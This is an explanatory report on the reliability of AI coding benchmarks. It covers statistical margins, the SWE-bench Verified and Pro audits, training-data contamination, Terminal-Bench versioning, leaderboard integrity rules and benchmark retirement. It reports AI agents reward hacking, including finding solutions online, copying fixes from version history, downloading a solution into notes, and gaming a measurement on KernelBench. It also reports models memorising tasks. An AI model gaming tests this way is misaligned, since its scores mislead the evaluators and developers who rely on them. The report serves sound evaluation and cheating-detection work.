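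Extra trials make each task's average more precise, but they don't add tasks or reduce the differences between task averages. When Cole and colleagues accounted for variation between trials as well as between tasks, the intervals changed by at most 0.3 points. Halving the margin of error would take about 104 tasks of the same kind, and reducing it to two points would take about 460.

Comparisons between models can be more precise than the scores themselves. GPT-6 Astra's interval runs from 36.5% to 51.9% and overlaps Fable's. If the two models had attempted separate sets of tasks, the interval for Fable's 10.4-point lead would run from about −1 to 22 points, and the lead could be due to chance. But they attempted the same tasks, so Cole and colleagues could take the difference on each one. This removes much of the variation in difficulty and narrows the interval to between 3.7 and 17.1 points.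 Publishers should therefore release per-task scores so that readers can make such comparisons.

Benchmark maintainers should explain what the margin of error on a score covers. The Terminal-Bench 2.1 leaderboard lists GPT-5.5 in Codex at 83.4% ± 2.2. With five trials on each of 89 tasks, treating every trial as independent would give a 95% margin of about 3.5 points. The printed margin is probably either one standard error or an interval that leaves out the uncertainty from the choice of tasks, and readers can't tell which from the number.

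### Public or private tasks

Outsiders can find faults in public tasks. Many of the repairs in Terminal-Bench 2.1 began as reports from users, and work by the Chinese developer Z.AI contributed to 11 of the 28 repaired tasks. But public tasks and their solutions end up in training data.

Private tasks are less likely to leak, but outsiders have to trust that they are sound. That is a lot to ask, because audits have found many faults in public benchmarks that their designers had already checked. Private tasks also aren't completely secret, since every trial sends the task's instructions to the model's developer unless the evaluator runs the model on its own machines.

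### How OpenAI abandoned SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in August 2024 to remove faulty tasks from SWE-bench. Three experts independently reviewed each of 1,699 tasks, and OpenAI kept 500. In the six months to February 2026, the best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit to find out whether the models or the tasks explained the slow progress.

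The audit covered the 138 tasks that the model o3 had not consistently solved in 64 runs. At least six software engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked any fault they reported. The audit found serious faults in 82 tasks (59.4%). In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required implementation details that the description didn't specify. For example, one test failed any solution that didn't use a function name that the description never mentioned. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description left out. One description covered a single bug, but the tests came from a fix for three. The remaining 5.1% had various other faults.

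The 82 tasks make up 16.4% of the benchmark. If none of them could be solved from the description alone, the highest honest score would be 83.6%, and the best models were already close to that. The true share of faulty tasks could be higher, because the audit left out the 362 tasks that o3 usually solved.

Yet GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One task's tests required a new option in Django, a toolkit for building websites. The option wasn't clearly specified in the task description, but GPT-5.2's written reasoning included the detail that Django had added it in about version 4.1.

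To look for more such cases, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models about every task: GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. GPT-5 had the answers and up to 15 turns to draw out what each model had memorized. A second model checked that GPT-5 hadn't revealed too much in the strongest cases. All three models could reproduce the maintainers' fix or exact wording from the task description for some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash did so for one task when given only the task's ID.

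This is strong evidence that all three had trained on some of the tasks. But OpenAI didn't estimate how many points the contamination added, so nobody can correct the old scores for it. The two problems also made each other worse, because when a test requires a name that the description doesn't mention, a model that remembers the repair can pass where a better programmer may fail.

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and urged other developers to do the same. Among the cards for leading models that Dong and colleagues collected, the last to include the benchmark is from April 2026.

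As a replacement, OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro, where the same kind of questioning had found fewer and milder cases of contamination. Scores on the 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and in July OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reported a new audit. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks. AI agents reviewed these and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 to be broken (27.4% of the benchmark), while software engineers judged 249 to be broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation less than five months after making it.

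If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that scores 80.3% must have passed at least a third of the broken ones, even if it passed all the sound ones. Some were easy to pass because their tests were too weak. On others, the model may have guessed, remembered or copied what the tests required.

OpenAI named no successor and called for new benchmarks written by experienced programmers specifically to test models. Artificial Analysis, which ranks models, had already replaced SWE-bench Pro with DeepSWE in its index of coding agents in June because some models had copied fixes from the version history. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the change raised GPT-5.5 in Codex from 65 to 76 points and moved it ahead of Claude Opus 4.8.

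### Compromises between public and private

A benchmark can publish a sample of its tasks and keep the rest private. If the designer chooses the sample at random, the public and private tasks should have roughly the same fault rate, and a model that does much better on the public tasks has probably seen them before. But this works only if evaluators use the private tasks for the main score. SWE-bench Pro draws on both public and private code, but OpenAI reported scores for and audited only the public tasks, so its estimate that 30% of tasks are faulty doesn't apply to the private ones.

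With delayed release, the designer keeps all the tasks private until new ones replace them, then publishes the old ones. Outsiders can then check the old scores and judge how carefully the designer works, but they can't fix a task until it is no longer used for scoring.

Fresh tasks are a more direct protection, because a model can't have memorised a task written after its training data was collected. OpenAI now favours tasks that experts write in private, and its benchmark GDPval uses them. But GDPval relies on trained reviewers for grading, which is expensive and gives up the deterministic verifier. Writing fresh tasks also takes continual work, and each new set needs the same tests and attacks as the first.

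Marker strings, also called *canary strings*, are unique pieces of text that let developers find benchmark files and remove them from training data. OWE-Bench puts one in every task file and every transcript it releases. The strings only work if developers search for them and nobody has removed them from the copies. A model that can recite the string has almost certainly seen the files, but one that can't may still have seen them. Marker strings are more useful for original tasks like OWE-Bench's. They would have done little for SWE-bench, whose repairs were already in unmarked public projects.

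The organiser can run all the submissions itself. This stops developers from changing the limits or the harness, but the organiser has to pay for the runs or charge for them. This approach works best with private tasks, because if the tasks are public, a developer can still build the answers into the agent.

### Keeping scores comparable after repairs

Even a repair that everyone agrees with makes old scores out of date. For example, scores rose by up to 12 points after the repairs in Terminal-Bench 2.1. Nine of the repaired tasks had broken after release, when something they relied on online changed.

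Benchmarks would still need repairs even if their tasks were checked more carefully before release. In Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 4.0* (2026), Justin Bauer, who reviews tasks for the benchmark, describes testing whether the hardest tasks in version 3.0 could be solved. A few could not, although they had passed every check.

Terminal-Bench now uses its version numbers to show what a change does to old results, as Terminal-Bench explained when it released version 4.0.0 in August:

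| Number that goes up | What changed | What to do with old results |
|---|---|---|
| First | The instruction, tools, limits or set of tasks | Run the agents again |
| Second | The verifier | Score the saved work again |
| Third | Documentation, or something else that doesn't affect scores | Keep them |

Each task also has its own version number, so a repair to one task doesn't require new trials on all the others. If a release changes the environment of two tasks out of 66, an evaluator who runs five trials per task has to repeat 10 trials instead of 330. Terminal-Bench's *Continuous Benchmarks* describes software that determines which results to keep, regrade or rerun.

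Regrading is possible only if the harness saved the agent's work and the verifier runs separately from the agent. Regrading can be unfair when the repair closes an exploit, because an agent that used the exploit will now fail, although it might have solved the task honestly if the exploit hadn't worked. Rerunning those trials is fairer.

Version 4.0 needed a full rerun because it gave every task an eight-hour time limit. It also repaired 19 tasks and removed eight. Two of the eight had solutions online, models refused to do two others, and two had unresolved problems with quality or compatibility. The last two were *saturated*, which Terminal-Bench defines as every model in the latest generation solving the task in all five trials. Removing saturated tasks lowers every leading model's score, so a developer who compares a new model's result on 4.0 with an older model's result on 3.0 could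 mistake this effect for a decline in capability. Terminal-Bench asks developers to cite the exact version and refer to its own leaderboard.

Rerunning every old model is expensive, and developers may have withdrawn some of them. Maintainers can instead rerun a few reference models on the new version and use their scores on both versions to convert between the scales. Dong and colleagues tried this on ALE-Bench, a set of 40 programming contests, by treating half of the contests as the old version and a harder half as the new one. With three reference agents, the conversion was within 1–3 points of the accuracy they got by rerunning every old model.

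Both halves contained the same kind of problem, though, whereas Terminal-Bench 3.0 added work in fields such as finance and engineering, and its scores don't convert as neatly. Claude Fable 5 scored 50 points lower on 3.0 than on 2.1, while Claude Opus 4.8 scored almost 58 points lower. When a new version measures different abilities, starting a new leaderboard is better than converting the scores.

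### Leaderboard entries that cheated

The Terminal-Bench 2.0 leaderboard rules treat cheating by agents differently from cheating by developers. If an agent earned a pass by reward hacking, for example by finding the solution online, that trial scores zero. If the developer altered the benchmark to gain an advantage or gave the agent information about particular tasks, the maintainers remove the whole entry and decide case by case whether the developer may submit again.

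The rules followed several incidents. OpenBlock had changed the time limits in an early entry for its agent, OB-1, and said it hadn't known this was forbidden. According to Terminal-Bench's *Leaderboard Integrity and Timeouts* (2025), OB-1 returned to first place after OpenBlock submitted new results with the correct limits. Terminal-Bench later removed an OB-1 entry because the agent's program contained encrypted solutions, and OpenBlock apologised publicly. Another company, QuantFlow, had uploaded the test files with its agent, which it called an accident. Terminal-Bench removed the entry but invited a new one. A third agent, ForgeCode, had downloaded a solution and copied it into its notes in several trials, so Terminal-Bench scored those trials as zero but kept the entry.

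It makes sense to treat hacking by an agent differently from cheating by its developer. If an agent hacked a few trials, scoring those trials as zero corrects its score, but if a developer supplied answers, none of the entry's results can be trusted.

Developers run their own trials, so the organiser needs evidence of what happened. Harbor's *Submit to a leaderboard* requires at least five trials of every task, all on the same version and with the standard limits, and a transcript of each pass. A program checks these conditions, a model reads the transcripts, and people make the final decision. The runs become public, and the developer generally can't edit or delete them.

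Harbor provides 1,000 labelled Terminal-Bench trials for testing models that screen transcripts. GPT-5.4 mini missed only five of the 837 cheating trials it judged, and wrongly flagged two of the 158 others. Those results are very good, but the trials contain kinds of cheating that were already known. If an agent passed 83% of 445 trials, or about 370, the screen would also wrongly flag about five of those passes at the same false-positive rate. Developers can therefore challenge Terminal-Bench's findings.

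### When to retire a benchmark

A benchmark can stop distinguishing between the best agents long before they solve all its tasks. Dong and colleagues tested for this by sorting agents into tiers. They went down the leaderboard and started a new tier whenever an agent was significantly worse than the leader of the current one. In September 2024, the top ten agents on SWE-bench Verified were spread over 19.2 points and formed three tiers. Two years later, the top ten were within 3.6 points and formed a single tier, although together they solved only 91% of the tasks.

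Errors in the tests were larger than the gaps between agents. The stronger tests from *SWE-ABS* rejected 17.7% of the typical agent's passes, while neighbouring agents on the leaderboard were usually 0.2–0.4 points apart. With the corrected results, the top tier shrank from 23 of the leading 30 agents to five, but the order of neighbours was still unreliable. The correction reversed eight of the 18 neighbouring pairs that had not been tied, about as many as when Dong and colleagues deleted the same share of passes at random.

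Publishing tiers instead of ranks would avoid false precision, but it wouldn't help anyone choose between agents in the same tier. Maintainers usually address this by releasing a harder version. For example, the gap between Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 was 12.7 points on Terminal-Bench 3.0, compared with 4.9 on version 2.1.

Dong and colleagues argue that scoring the same tasks differently is sometimes enough to separate the top models. Contest scores divide the top ten models on ALE-Bench into three tiers. If a model passes by beating the median human contestant, all ten fall into one tier, because nearly half of all runs pass and get no credit for a larger margin. Raising the pass mark to the contest winner's level gives two tiers, but 89% of the models released before 2026 then score zero on every task.

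They propose a score that keeps rising after the agent beats the reference solution. For a submission that passes the verifier, it is

log(J / J₀) / log(J₁ / J₀)

with a minimum of 0 and a maximum of 3. J is the measured result, J₀ the baseline and J₁ the reference. If a database starts at 100 queries a second and the reference solution reaches 200, an agent that reaches 400 scores log 4 / log 2, or 2. A submission that fails the verifier scores 0.

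Such a score gives agents more reason to game the measurement, as one did on KernelBench. The maximum limits how much a single exploit can add to the score, but the verifier still has to prevent the exploit. Many tasks also have nothing suitable to measure. Dong and colleagues found that only 18 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0 compared a quantity with a threshold. On MLE-bench, where pass-or-fail scoring still separated the best agents, their score separated those agents slightly less well than pass-or-fail scoring did.

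Before retiring a benchmark that no longer ranks the best agents, a designer should therefore repair its tests and see whether more tasks or a continuous score would separate those agents. If neither does, the designer should close the leaderboard to new leading models. It should close sooner if contamination is widespread, because better scoring can't remove what a model has memorized. The benchmark may still be useful for comparing weaker models if they haven't seen its answers. The designer should keep the final version available with its tests, saved submissions and list of known faults, so that people can check the scores that developers published while it was in use.
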